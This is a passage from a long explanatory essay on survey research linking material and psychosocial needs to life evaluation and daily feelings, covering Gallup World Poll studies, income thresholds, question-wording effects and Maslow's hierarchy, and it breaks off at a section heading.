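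The missing people would include students, retired people and those who look after a home, as well as the unemployed. In countries where few women have paid work, most of those left out would be women. De Neve and Ward found that working-age men who were neither employed nor looking for work rated their lives much lower than men in full-time jobs and felt worse from day to day. Women in this position also rated their lives lower, but by less, and their daily feelings were about the same as those of women in full-time jobs.

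It is hard to predict how excluding people without jobs affects Tay and Diener's correlations. Removing people who have both unmet needs and low ladder answers usually makes a link look weaker than it is. But a need such as mastery might matter less to retired people than to workers, in which case including retired people would weaken the link. The percentages for the two extreme groups may also not hold for the general population. Gallup's weights cannot correct for this, because they are meant to make a country's whole sample representative, not the half who have jobs.

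The World Poll's sampling leaves out other people with urgent needs. Interviewers skip places they can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026) also excludes dormitories, barracks and other group quarters, and in face-to-face surveys it requires a household to have its own cooking facilities, even if these are only a small fire in a courtyard. Such rules would exclude many homeless people. Some national samples have been much narrower. Gallup's *Country Data Set Details* shows that in Cuba in 2006, interviewers covered only Havana and Santiago, where about a third of the population lived.

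Gallup warns that respondents under some authoritarian governments may not be fully candid, which could inflate scores. This is a particular problem for the question about freedom in life. If people who feel unfree say otherwise out of fear, Tay and Diener will have counted some of them as autonomous, and the link between autonomy and well-being will look weaker in those countries than it is.

### Evidence from other studies

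Other studies have tested parts of Tay and Diener's result with different samples or questions. For social support, the most useful check comes from Calvo and colleagues, who analysed interviews with 214,966 people from 2005 to 2009. Fewer people than that had answered the work question by 2012, so their sample must include many who never answered it. The link they found between having someone to count on and well-being therefore probably does not depend on leaving out people without jobs. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both used World Poll interviews from overlapping years.

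De Neve and Ward also looked at employees in the European Social Survey, which has different questions. Employees tended to report higher well-being if they had more autonomy, varied work that required learning new things, support from colleagues and a secure job. Those whose work put their health or safety at risk tended to report lower well-being. These findings match Tay and Diener's results for autonomy, mastery and social support, and strengthen the case that safety matters when researchers measure it by more than crime. But the survey covers only Europe, and the questions concern needs at work rather than in life as a whole.

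*Work Enjoyment Strongly Linked to Overall Wellbeing*, a Gallup analysis by Diego-Rosell, covers more than 350,000 employed adults in 149 countries between 2020 and 2025. People who enjoyed their daily work stood more than a full step higher on the ladder than those who did not. This relates only loosely to Tay and Diener's test, because enjoyment is closer to a feeling than to a need. The findings on choice are more relevant to autonomy. Having a choice of job and a sense of purpose at work were especially important for some groups, including full-time employees and people in lower-income economies. This suggests that the link between autonomy and life evaluation extends beyond rich countries, at least among employed people.

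## Do material and psychosocial needs go with different kinds of well-being?

In Tay and Diener's data, having enough food and shelter was the best predictor of how people rated their lives, but it barely predicted whether they had enjoyed the previous day. Social support and respect predicted enjoyment much better. A study from the year before had found a similar split between money and psychosocial needs. Later research has largely confirmed the split, but has also shown that having friends and freedom goes with both life evaluation and feelings, while money goes mainly with life evaluation.

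### Two kinds of prosperity

Diener, Ng, Harter and Arora wanted to know why richer people report higher well-being. They used the first round of the World Poll, from 2005 and 2006, with up to 136,839 respondents in 132 countries. They added predictors to their statistical models one group at a time and recorded how much more of the variance each group explained.

Income explained 19% of the variance in life evaluation (a correlation of about 0.44) but only 3% in positive feelings (about 0.17). Psychosocial needs explained 20% of the variance in positive feelings (about 0.45). The questions about these needs covered respect, choice, learning, using one's skills and having people to count on. In the University of Illinois announcement *Can money buy happiness?*, Diener called the small correlation between income and positive feelings "pretty shocking".

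A drawback of adding predictors in steps is that the group entered first gets credit for any explained variance it shares with later groups. For example, people with higher incomes are more likely to have enough food, so if income enters first, basic needs get credit only for what income has not already predicted. The order matters little for positive feelings. Income explained so little of their variance that it could reduce the share explained by psychosocial needs by at most 3 percentage points, to 17%. For life evaluation, the order could change the result a good deal.

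### How much each need contributes

Tay and Diener addressed the problem of order by calculating relative weights, which in effect average each predictor's contribution over every possible order of entry. Suppose that in the invented village, food alone explains 8% of the variance in ladder answers, friendship alone explains 5%, and the two together explain 10%. The combined figure is less than 13% because villagers with enough food also tend to have more friends.

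| Order of entry | Credit to food | Credit to friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Food first | 8% | 2% |
| Friendship first | 5% | 5% |
| Average | 6.5% | 3.5% |

Of the 10% that food and friendship explain together, food accounts for 6.5 points and friendship for 3.5, so their relative weights are 65% and 35%. The calculation works the same way with six needs, which have 720 possible orders.

A relative weight is a need's share of the explained variance, so a need with a large weight can still account for only a small part of the differences between people. In Tay and Diener's results, basic needs had a weight of 63% for life evaluation and 3% for positive feelings. Multiplying each weight by the proportion of variance that all six needs together explained gives that need's share of the total variance.

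| | Life evaluation | Positive feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Explained by all six needs | 13% | 23% |
| Relative weight of basic needs | 63% | 3% |
| Explained by basic needs | About 8% | Under 1% |
| Explained by the other five needs | About 5% | About 22% |

The other five needs thus explained more than four times as much of the variance in positive feelings as in life evaluation. Social support and respect contributed most. Weiting Ng and Ed Diener later compared respect, autonomy and social support in a study of 838,151 people in 158 countries. The newspaper Dawn (2014) reports that respect was the strongest predictor of positive feelings.

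Some of the contrast may arise because the questions about respect and enjoyment cover only the previous day, while those about food and the ladder cover a longer period. The low figure for basic needs means that people without enough food or shelter reported enjoyment and laughter almost as often as others whose needs for respect, friendship and so on were met to a similar degree. Poverty could still reduce enjoyment by depriving people of respect or time with friends, but the analysis would attribute most of that loss to those needs instead of to basic needs.

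### What changes when income is added

Relative weights depend on which predictors are in the model. Suppose a researcher in the village adds income, which alone explains 12% of the variance in ladder answers and overlaps heavily with food. Income and food together explain 14%, income and friendship 15%, and all three 16%. Averaging each predictor's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them gives the following results.

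| | Without income | With income |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 6.5% | 4.2% |
| Friendship | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Income | Not included | 8.7% |
| Total | 10% | 16% |

Food's estimated contribution to the ladder answers falls by more than a third when income is added to the model, although the villagers are just as hungry and give the same answers. Friendship's contribution falls little because friendship overlaps less with income. Food may still matter as much as it seemed to, because buying food is one of the main things a poor villager does with income. The model with income only estimates how much people with enough food differ from people with the same income who lack it.

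The same overlap appears in the real data. The World Database of Happiness lists Diener and colleagues' results for "luxury conveniences", defined as having a television, a computer and internet access at home. Having these conveniences had a correlation of 0.39 with life evaluation. Once the model included income, needs and satisfaction with living standards, people who were one standard deviation higher on conveniences were only 0.10 standard deviations higher on life evaluation. The corresponding figures for national income were 0.44 and 0.22.

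The 19% for income and the 8% for basic needs come from different models and partly count the same thing, so adding them doesn't show that material conditions explain 27% of the variance in life evaluation. It is safer to conclude that material conditions, whether measured by money or by food and shelter, predict life evaluation much better than they predict positive feelings.

### Negative feelings fit neither side

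The six needs explained only 10% of the variance in negative feelings. The most important were basic needs, which are material, and respect and autonomy, which are psychosocial. One reason for this mix may be that researchers combine several unpleasant emotions into a single score. Worry about being unable to pay for food, for example, raises the score by the same amount as anger at a manager's insult.

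Money has little direct connection with negative feelings. The World Database of Happiness lists results from a study of rising incomes by Diener, Tay and Shigehiro Oishi, based on 806,526 people. A country's average household income had a correlation of −0.08 with negative feelings, which could be due to chance, and 0.26 with positive feelings.

But poverty can make other troubles worse. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) found that in the United States, divorce, illness and being alone went with more emotional pain among people with low incomes than among people with higher incomes. It also found that health, loneliness and caring for someone were relatively better predictors of daily emotions, while income and education were more closely related to life evaluation. The World Poll questions that Tay and Diener used did not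 cover health, which may partly explain why their six needs predicted negative feelings so poorly.

### Needs or wants?

Diener and colleagues found that basic and psychosocial needs accounted for some of the link between income and life evaluation, but satisfaction with one's standard of living and ownership of conveniences accounted for more. The link was also slightly stronger in rich countries than in poor ones, even though most people in rich countries have enough to eat. These findings suggest that money matters for more than the food and shelter it buys.

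Both results suggest that people rate their lives partly by whether they have what they want. This makes it harder to identify needs by looking for whatever predicts ladder scores, since things people want but don't need, such as holiday homes, may predict them too.

The evidence on conveniences is ambiguous, however. Most people in rich countries answer all the questions about food and shelter favourably, so their answers don't distinguish a comfortable household from a wealthy one. Televisions and computers were less common in 2005, and counting them distinguishes people over a wider range of incomes. Conveniences could therefore predict life evaluation better than food and shelter do, even if food mattered far more to people who lacked it. An internet connection is also not purely a luxury, because it can help someone find work or keep in touch with family.

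Satisfaction with one's standard of living has a different weakness. It is a judgement about part of one's life, and the ladder measures a judgement about the whole, so a gloomy person will tend to give low answers to both, whatever they own. *International Determinants of Subjective Well-Being: Living in a Subjectively Material World* (Diego-Rosell, Bird and Tortora, 2018) covers 370,635 people in 153 countries and also emphasises how people perceive their material circumstances. Its measure of daily feelings counts respectful treatment as one of three positive answers, so it is not suited to testing whether respect predicts feelings.

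The evidence is mixed on whether money matters more to life satisfaction in poorer countries. Partly because of Maslow's theory, Diener and Diener (1995) expected financial satisfaction to predict life satisfaction better in poorer countries, and found that it did. Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) found that the link between income and life satisfaction within countries was similar in most of the world.

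Needs could matter more than wants even if the link between income and life evaluation were equally strong everywhere, because researchers usually measure income on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year predicts the same rise in life evaluation as going from $50,000 to $100,000, so an extra $1,000 predicts a rise about 35 times as large for someone who starts with $1,000 as for someone who starts with $50,000. An extra dollar predicts the largest rise for the poorest people, who are likely to spend it on food and shelter, but additional income continues to predict higher life evaluation long after people have enough of both.

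A theory based on desires can explain both facts. In a review of research on income, Diener and Biswas-Diener (2002) argue that the basic-needs explanation is a special case of the idea that money helps when it lets people fulfil their material desires. Very poor people mostly want food and shelter, and richer people want other things. The theory also predicts that more money will do little for people whose desires grow faster than their income. In the American Psychological Association's *Rising Incomes That Coincide With Higher Optimism Key to Well-Being* (2012), Diener similarly warned that a higher income might not help people who had expected to earn even more.

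People usually want the things they need, so the desire theory does not show that needs are unimportant. To separate needs from desires, researchers would have to study cases where what people need differs from what they want, such as people who gain a convenience they had never wanted, or people who are content with too little food. The World Poll was not designed to study such cases.

### Comfort and pleasure

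The economist Tibor Scitovsky suggested why money might improve people's judgements of their lives without giving them many more enjoyable days. In *The Joyless Economy* (1976), he distinguished comfort from pleasure. Comfort is the absence of pain, cold, effort and other discomforts. Pleasure comes from stimulation, such as a new idea or good company, and from the change from discomfort to comfort.

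Someone who comes in from the snow enjoys a warm room. After an hour they are still comfortable but no longer notice the warmth, and someone who stayed indoors all day never had that pleasure. Scitovsky thought that people in rich countries bought too much comfort and too little stimulation, partly because they soon take comforts for granted but would hate to give them up.

His distinction fits much of the evidence. People judging their lives as a whole can count a warm house as an advantage even if it gave them no pleasure yesterday. Learning something, using a skill or talking with friends can be stimulating every day, and these activities are among the best predictors of positive feelings.

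Negative feelings are harder for the theory to explain. If money mainly buys relief from discomfort, richer people should have clearly fewer negative feelings, but income predicts them only weakly. This may be partly because the survey questions cover worry, sadness and anger but not cold or tiring housework. Respect does not fit the theory well either, because being treated politely is hardly a form of stimulation. Television is also a poor fit, since Diener and colleagues counted it as a convenience but most people buy one for entertainment.

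A better test would follow families before and after they buy, say, their first washing machine. Scitovsky's theory predicts a burst of positive feelings that soon fades, and a longer-lasting rise in how families rate their lives.

### Does more money stop improving people's days?

Kahneman and Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans from 2008 and 2009, according to Princeton University's *Higher income improves life rating but not emotional well-being* (2010). Life evaluation rose steadily with the logarithm of income. Emotional well-being also rose with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. They concluded that a high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness".

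Matthew Killingsworth, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, then found no such limit. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he collected more than a million reports from Americans about how they felt when asked. Well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why they had disagreed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. In their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, they reanalysed the reports of momentary feelings and found that both earlier studies were partly right. Happiness did level off, but only among the least happy 20% of people. According to the business school's journal, Knowledge at Wharton, happiness in this group rose with income up to $100,000 and then stopped rising. In the middle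 of the range it rose steadily, and among the happiest people it rose faster above $100,000. The slower rise at the bottom and the faster rise at the top cancel out, so the overall trend is a straight line.

Kahneman and Deaton missed this in 2010 because their questions about feelings allowed only a yes or a no. Someone who had a pleasant day and someone who had a wonderful one would both say they had enjoyed themselves, so the score could not rise any further, which Killingsworth and colleagues call a ceiling effect. Such questions can identify unhappy people well but cannot distinguish between degrees of happiness, so Kahneman and Deaton had mostly been measuring unhappiness.

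This matters for the worldwide evidence because the World Poll also uses yes-or-no questions about feelings. Of the people in Tay and Diener's sample who had all six needs met, 89% reported both positive feelings, so any further effect of money would barely show in their answers. The 3% that Diener and colleagues reported for income may therefore be too low. But psychosocial needs explained 20% of the variance in the same answers, so a ceiling alone cannot explain why income explained so much less.

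The revision overturns the claim that more money stops mattering to most people's feelings at $75,000. It does not show that money affects feelings as strongly as it affects life evaluation, because feelings can improve steadily with income but only slightly. The evidence also comes only from the United States, so it is a weak guide to poor countries.

### Communities with little money

In the 2022 World Happiness Report, no country with a GDP per person below $4,500 had an average ladder answer above 5.5. For *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes*, Galbraith, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) interviewed 2,966 people at 19 rural sites in 18 countries, in communities that national surveys can easily overlook. All the communities depended on farming, fishing, herding or foraging, and many respondents identified as Indigenous. Only 64% of the households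 had received any cash during the study period.

The interviewers asked people to rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 6.8 overall and above 8 at four sites, as high as in the richest countries. The researchers estimated each household's wealth by adding up the local prices of the manufactured goods it owned, such as cooking pots, phones and motorbikes.

| Community | Average household assets | Average satisfaction |
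|---|---|---|
| Farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala | $3,503 | 8.6 |
| People on the Juruá River, Brazil | $2,213 | 8.4 |
| Tibetans in Shangri-la county, China | $42,448 | 7.9 |
| Tsimane' in Bolivia | $1,360 | 6.3 |
| Mongolians in the Ordos Desert, China | $32,157 | 5.3 |
| Farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe | $71 | 5.1 |

Richer communities still tended to be more satisfied. A tenfold difference in estimated income went with a difference of 0.9 points, compared with 1.2 steps between countries in the Gallup data. But the small communities' scores were much higher at low incomes. At $1,000 per person, their trend line is at about 7.4, compared with about 3.8 for the Gallup line.

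Part of this gap comes from the difference in questions. People usually rate their satisfaction higher than their place on the ladder. In the latest World Values Survey, which asks about satisfaction, national averages were 1.0 point higher than Gallup's for the same countries and had no clear link with income. Subtracting one point from 7.4 still leaves a gap of 2.6, though the difference between the questions tends to be larger at low incomes.

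Comparisons between the sites are also uncertain. One research partner was responsible for the interviews at each site, and some partners explained the question at more length or gave examples. Sites where interviewers gave examples averaged 5.8, and the others averaged 7.1. Galbraith and colleagues point out that this difference is not statistically significant, but with examples at only four sites, even a real effect would be hard to detect. In Kumbungu in Ghana, the average was 5.5 and the standard deviation only 0.5, so nearly everyone must have answered 5 or 6. People there may have used the scale differently from people in Bolivia, where the standard deviation was 2.5.

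Even so, the high averages are unlikely to be a fluke of one survey. In *Happy without money*, Miñarro and colleagues (2021) studied communities that used very little money in two countries. They found high well-being on three measures, and the highest life satisfaction where people used money least.

These studies are good evidence that a community can report high life satisfaction with very little money. They do not show that people can be satisfied without meeting their basic needs, because families who grow or catch their own food can eat well without much cash. Galbraith and colleagues cite a study of 33 similar communities where cash income averaged $593 a year per adult in 2018 prices. Adding the value of crops, livestock and forest products brought the average to $2,174. Cash income is therefore a poor measure of need fulfilment in such places.

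Differences in household wealth explained only about 5% of the variance in individual satisfaction. Adding the village each person lived in raised this to 35%. Something about the villages other than their average wealth must affect satisfaction, or at least how people report it. Galbraith and colleagues suggest social support, trust and contact with nature, but they base this on other research. Their study therefore fits the idea that meeting psychosocial needs can make up for a lack of money, but does not test it.

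### National averages since 2005

The World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by their ladder answers, offers a test with more years of data. Its 2026 edition includes *International evidence on happiness and social media*, in which Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) predicted national averages in 155 countries from 2005 to 2025 using six factors: GDP per person, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, satisfaction with one's freedom, generosity and perceived corruption. Together, these factors explained 76% of the variance in life evaluation, 43% in positive feelings and 35% in negative feelings. These figures are much higher than Tay and Diener's partly because they describe national averages.

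The table gives three of the results in more familiar units. Each row compares two countries that are alike on the other five factors. Feelings are measured by the percentage of people who answered yes, averaged over three questions.

| Difference between the countries | Ladder steps | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One has twice the GDP per person | +0.21 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
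| 10% more of its people have someone to count on | +0.28 | +3.1 points | −3.4 points |
| 10% more of its people are satisfied with their freedom | +0.15 | +3.9 points | −0.9 points |

(In the last two rows, "10% more" means a difference such as 90% instead of 80%.)

As in the earlier studies, wealth predicts life evaluation but not feelings. Social support predicts all three parts of well-being about equally strongly, after allowing for their different scales. Psychosocial needs therefore matter for life evaluation as well as feelings, so even a government concerned only with its country's place in the rankings has reason to care about social support.

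Wealth may improve feelings more than the table suggests, because the comparison leaves out any benefit money brings through the other five factors. For example, if a country has more freedom because it is richer, the resulting enjoyment is attributed to freedom. This may be why national income correlated with positive feelings at 0.26 in the study of rising incomes but had no clear link with them here.

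Negative feelings again differ from the other kinds of well-being. Other things being equal, they were slightly more common in countries where people live longer in good health. Perceived corruption predicted negative feelings but not positive ones.

Helliwell and colleagues also checked whether people's moods were producing the results, since the same respondents answered the questions about support, freedom and the ladder. They randomly split each country's respondents in half and used one half's answers about their circumstances to predict the other half's average ladder score. The links weakened by less than 6%, so individual moods cannot explain much of them. A habit shared across a country, such as avoiding extreme answers, could still distort the results because it would affect both halves.

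Finally, Helliwell and colleagues added feelings to the model of life evaluation. Positive feelings strongly predicted ladder scores, while negative feelings added nothing. The ladder's link with freedom weakened by about half and its link with social support by about a fifth, but its link with GDP did not weaken. They infer that freedom improves people's judgements of their lives largely by making their days more enjoyable. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are happy with their lives may feel freer and enjoy themselves more. Experiments that give people money or other help can better show what causes what.

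## Could the way the questions are asked produce these results?

Part of the split between material and psychosocial needs could come from the questionnaire. Tay and Diener scored social support partly by whether people had felt love the day before, and love is itself a feeling. Most of their psychosocial questions covered the same day as the questions about enjoyment, while those about food and shelter covered a year. This difference in timing probably makes respect and friendship look more important for enjoyment than they are. The ladder on which people rated their lives is a less serious problem. The image might lead people to think about money, but the evidence suggests that it has little to do with the link between money and life evaluation.

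### Feelings counted as needs

Tay and Diener asked about feelings of love and pride when measuring needs, and counted pride towards respect. Love, pride and enjoyment are all pleasant emotions, and people who feel one often feel the others. These needs and positive feelings are therefore linked partly because both measures include pleasant emotions.

Suppose that in the invented village, 80 of the 160 adults had a good day yesterday and 80 had a bad one. In each group, 64 people have someone to count on, so having someone to count on is unrelated to the kind of day they had. Of these 64, 48 felt love yesterday in the good-day group, but only 32 did in the bad-day group. Under Tay and Diener's rule that both answers must be favourable, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second have met their need for social support. The correlation between meeting the need and having a good day is therefore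 0.2, and it comes entirely from the question about love.

Dropping the question about love would give researchers a cleaner test, but of a narrower need. If the need is for relatedness in the self-determination theorists' sense, people may experience having that need met as feeling loved. A widow whose neighbour would drive her to hospital has someone to count on, but she may still lack love.

Diener and colleagues' 2010 study used neither the love question nor the pride question. Answers to its psychosocial questions still predicted positive feelings far better than income did, so the split doesn't depend on those two questions. Calvo and colleagues' link between positive feelings and having someone to count on doesn't depend on them either, because the question about having someone to count on doesn't mention emotion.

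The overlap would have been much worse if Tay and Diener had used Gallup's own index of positive experience, which includes respect and learning among its five yes-or-no questions, instead of counting only enjoyment and smiling or laughing. Even if the five answers were unrelated and equally varied, each would have a correlation of 0.45 with the total because it makes up a fifth of it. Respect would then "explain" 20% of the variance in the index, as much as all the psychosocial questions explained in the 2010 study, without having any connection to enjoyment or laughter.

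The index is less of a problem when it doesn't include the predictor. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023), in *Estimating the association between Facebook adoption and well-being in 72 countries*, compared it with the spread of Facebook, which none of its five questions mentions. Other well-being scales overlap with needs in the same way as Gallup's. The Pemberton Happiness Index, presented in *Construction and validation of a measure of integrative well-being in seven languages*, includes ten questions about the previous day, such as whether people did something that made them proud, learned something interesting or felt disrespected.

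### One good day

Five of Tay and Diener's eight psychosocial questions were about the previous day. These covered love, respectful treatment, pride, learning and choosing how to spend one's time. All the questions about feelings were also about the previous day, but none of the six questions about basic needs and safety were.

The question about respect covers yesterday, while the question about food covers the past year. This difference matters even if everyone answers accurately. Two waiters might receive equal respect over a year, but if one had friendly customers yesterday and the other had rude ones, the first would report both respect and enjoyment and the second would report neither. Respect may have made the difference to their day, but their answers are weak evidence of how well each is usually treated. A labourer who ran out of money for food last spring may have eaten well yesterday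 and laughed with his children, so a question about the whole year cannot show how hunger affects people on the days when they are hungry.

Inaccuracies in people's answers can also create links between those answers. Someone in a cheerful mood may remember yesterday's customers as more polite than they were, but mood should have less influence on whether the same person remembers a burglary. Some people also tend to say yes to whatever an interviewer asks. Unlike cheerfulness, this habit makes their lives look better on some questions, such as whether they felt respected, and worse on others, such as whether they felt worried or lacked money for food.

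| Link | Effect of a cheerful mood | Effect of a habit of saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosocial needs and positive feelings | Looks stronger | Looks stronger |
| Psychosocial needs and negative feelings | Looks stronger | Looks weaker |
| Basic needs and positive feelings | Looks somewhat stronger | Looks weaker |
| Basic needs and negative feelings | Looks somewhat stronger | Looks stronger |

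The last column resembles Tay and Diener's results. The needs they measured predicted positive feelings better than negative ones, and basic needs mattered for negative feelings but hardly at all for positive ones. A habit of saying yes could have produced some of this pattern, though nobody has shown that the habit is strong enough to explain much of it. Vuorre and Przybylski note that earlier research found only small differences between world regions in how people respond to these questions. This supports comparisons between regions, but people within a region could still differ in how they respond.

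Gallup's scoring adds a smaller problem of the same kind. According to Makridis, the positive index counts "don't know" answers and refusals as 0, the same as "no". A reserved person who declines to answer several questions will therefore seem to have had a worse day than someone who guesses.

Neither respondents having a good day nor their habit of saying yes can explain the whole split. In the national averages from 2005 to 2025, social support and freedom also predicted positive feelings better than wealth did, and the questions about support and freedom weren't limited to the previous day.

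An American experiment also supports the part of the split that concerns money. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, surveyed 4,339 people online and questioned 4,031 of them again at least two weeks later. Each time, they randomly assigned people to one of three sets of questions about the previous day's feelings. One set used Gallup's yes-or-no format and the others used five- or seven-point scales. The format affected how the feelings related to people's characteristics, and the finer scales were more reliable. But income had no consistent relation with feelings, although it strongly predicted life evaluation. The weak link between money and feelings is therefore unlikely to result only from the yes-or-no format. The experiment does not show how much that format inflates the link between feelings and respect.

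### Does the ladder make people think of money?

A ladder has a top and a bottom, like a social hierarchy. If the image leads people to rate their wealth or status instead of their lives, money will predict their answers even if it doesn't affect how they judge their lives.

In 2022, psychologists tested what the ladder image brings to mind by surveying 1,581 British adults recruited online. One group answered the standard ladder question, another answered it without the ladder, and a third answered it without the ladder or any mention of "top" and "bottom". Two more groups rated how close they were to their happiest or most harmonious possible life. Participants then wrote five short descriptions of what each end of the scale meant to them. The psychologists counted how many words in the descriptions of the upper end appeared on standard lists of words about power and money.

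| Version of the question | Words about power or money |
|---|---|
| Standard ladder | 17.3% |
| No ladder | 11.3% |
| No ladder, top or bottom | 7.0% |
| Most harmonious life | About 5% |

Removing the ladder also led people to write more about financial security and comfort and less about being rich, though they still mentioned money. The standard question may therefore draw attention to wants, such as a holiday home, and away from needs, such as rent.

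The participants also said which level they would prefer. The average was 8.4 with the standard ladder and 8.9 without it, and fewer than a third of those who saw the standard version wanted to be on step 10. Someone who places themselves on step 8 may therefore already be where they want to be, even if the researcher interprets the two steps above them as a sign that something is lacking.

The cleanest comparison is between the standard ladder and the version without it, because the psychologists randomly assigned people to these two groups at the same time. They recruited the other three groups a month later, but the groups were similar in age and social status, so the delay probably made little difference.

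It is less clear whether the ladder image changes the scores themselves. People who were one standard deviation higher in perceived social status averaged 0.54 standard deviations higher on the standard question, compared with 0.43 when the question didn't mention a ladder. But chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. People had also reported their status by placing themselves on a ladder, so the shared image could have strengthened the link with the standard question. And a person can associate the top step with millionaires but still choose their own step by thinking about their family. The experiment therefore shows that the wording affects what people think the scale means, but gives only weak evidence that it makes money a better predictor of their answers.

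### Asking about satisfaction instead

A more direct test is to ask the same people about their life satisfaction, without a ladder, and see whether money matters less. Helliwell, Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *International Evidence on the Social Context of Well-Being*, had suspected that the ladder encouraged people to think in material terms and urged Gallup to add a satisfaction question. Early results from 53 countries seemed to support this suspicion, because satisfaction scores were higher than ladder scores and the gap was smaller in richer countries. With data from more countries, the relation between this gap and national income was no longer statistically significant.

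They then analysed data from 52,657 people in 80 countries who had answered both questions. Each row of the table compares people who are alike on the other things the researchers measured.

| Difference between people | Ladder | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the household income | +0.26 | +0.30 |
| Lacked money for food, beyond what income predicts | −0.68 | −0.73 |
| Has someone to count on | +0.49 | +0.45 |
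| Feels free to choose what to do with their life | +0.36 | +0.47 |

Income and food mattered at least as much for satisfaction as for answers to the ladder question. They would have mattered less if the ladder question were responsible for the link with money. This is the best evidence that the link between basic needs and higher life evaluation is real. Freedom may matter somewhat more for satisfaction, so the exact share of each need could change with the wording.

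Padgett, Felton and colleagues (2026), in *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril’s Ladder*, reached a similar result with about 197,000 people in 22 countries. Partly because of the British experiment, they predicted that financial security would correlate more strongly with the ladder than with satisfaction. The average correlations were almost identical, at 0.33 for the ladder and 0.34 for satisfaction. Good relationships, however, correlated less strongly with the ladder (0.36) than with satisfaction (0.46). So the ladder might make money look relatively important by capturing less of everything else.

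The layout of that survey could also explain the difference. Interviewers asked the ladder question at the start. They asked about satisfaction a little later, right after a question about happiness and in the same set as questions about health and relationships. People may give similar answers to neighbouring questions, which would raise satisfaction's correlations with the rest of the set. The interviewers also told people to keep picturing the ladder throughout, so the survey never tested satisfaction without the image. Helliwell and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because Gallup's satisfaction question came near the end of the interview and didn't mention a ladder.

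National averages of life satisfaction in the World Values Survey seem to point the other way, since they have no clear link with national income. But results depend on who runs the survey as well as how the question is worded. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compared how countries rank on different questions in different surveys. When the same people answered both of Gallup's questions, the two rankings correlated at 0.92. When the World Values Survey and Gallup asked the same satisfaction question, the correlation was only 0.69. African countries averaged 1.8 points higher in the World Values Survey than in Gallup's. Something about how these organizations carry out their surveys must affect the answers, but nobody yet knows what.

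The choice of question can change a country's ranking without much changing how people's circumstances predict their scores within that country. The same study used 15 facts about people's lives, such as income, unemployment and marriage, to predict both ladder and satisfaction scores in 22 countries. The two sets of results agreed closely, even in Egypt, where average satisfaction was 2.7 points higher than the average ladder score. Egypt's place in a world ranking therefore depends heavily on which question is used, but income and unemployment can predict differences among Egyptians in much the same way on either one.

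### Careless answers and weak links

Random error in the answers makes real links look weaker, unlike the problems discussed so far, which could create false ones. Gallup's short scales, which combine a few yes-or-no answers, have reliabilities of only 0.58 and 0.65. If a perfectly measured need had a true correlation of 0.5 with what each scale is meant to measure, the correlations in the data would be about 0.38 and 0.40. Questions about respect are probably noisier than those about hunger, since people have to judge what counts as respectful. Random error alone would therefore make respect look less important than it is.

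Some countries have much more of this noise than others. Among Tanzanians who put themselves on step 0 of the ladder, the most common satisfaction rating was also 0, but nearly half as many people chose 10. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* suggests that some respondents may be answering almost at random. In Padgett and colleagues' data, the ladder's average correlation with the other well-being questions was 0.64 in Japan but only 0.21 in Tanzania.

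This may help to explain Tay and Diener's puzzling results for Southeast Asia, where social support, respect and autonomy barely predicted life evaluation. In the Philippines, the ladder's average correlation with other well-being questions was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for satisfaction, the largest gap among the 22 countries. Indonesia had a similar gap. The ladder may measure well-being less well there, so the three needs might have predicted satisfaction better. But noise in the ladder is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it would have to shrink an underlying correlation of 0.2 by at least four-fifths to bring it to 0.04 or below.

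### Separating the needs from the format

Researchers could start with Gallup's existing data, leaving out the love and pride questions and any other predictors that ask about yesterday. They could then check within each country whether having someone to count on still predicts enjoyment better than having enough food. This would remove most of the overlap but leave respect untested, because both of Tay and Diener's questions about respect cover the previous day.

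Settling how much of the split is real would require a new survey that asks about food and respect over the same period. Interviewers would ask a random half of the sample whether they had enough to eat and were treated with respect yesterday. They would ask the other half the same questions about the past year. Some questions would be worded so that "no" is the favourable answer, to reveal any habit of saying yes. Everyone would rate their feelings on a finer scale, with a randomly chosen half of each group doing so two weeks later instead of in the same interview.

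A survey could test this by asking about both respect and food over a year, then asking about feelings in a later interview. If respect still predicted feelings better than food did, the question format would not explain the difference. If the gap shrank, the size of the reduction would show how much the format contributed. The survey would have to include many people who sometimes go hungry, because yesterday's meals cannot predict feelings in a place where everyone ate.

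## Must basic needs be met before other needs matter?

Friendship and respect seem to improve people's lives even when they lack enough food, money or safety. In Tay and Diener's data, meeting one need was associated with about the same gain in well-being whether or not a person had met the others. Countries tend to meet basic needs first as they develop, but many individuals meet their needs in a different order. The evidence is most limited for people close to starving, who were Maslow's main example.

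### Three meanings of "hierarchy"

Someone who calls human needs a hierarchy could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Meaning | A case that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of pursuit | People want the most basic unmet need most | A refugee skips meals to pay for calls to her family |
| Order of fulfilment | People meet basic needs before other needs | A close and loving family is often short of food |
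| Order of benefit | Meeting other needs improves well-being only after people have met the basic ones | A hungry man is happier with friends than without them |

Maslow was mainly concerned with what people want, and he could be right about that even if the other two claims are false. Those claims could also be true if he is wrong. For example, if food is easier to get than respect, most people will have food first, even if they want both equally.

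Researchers can use the World Poll to test the order of benefit fairly directly, because interviewers ask people what they have and how they feel. The poll is less suited to testing the order of fulfilment, which is a sequence in time, because interviewers question each person only once. Still, if people meet basic needs first, few should have respect without having enough food. The poll cannot test the order of pursuit, because interviewers don't ask people which need they most want to meet.

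### Does friendship help hungry people?

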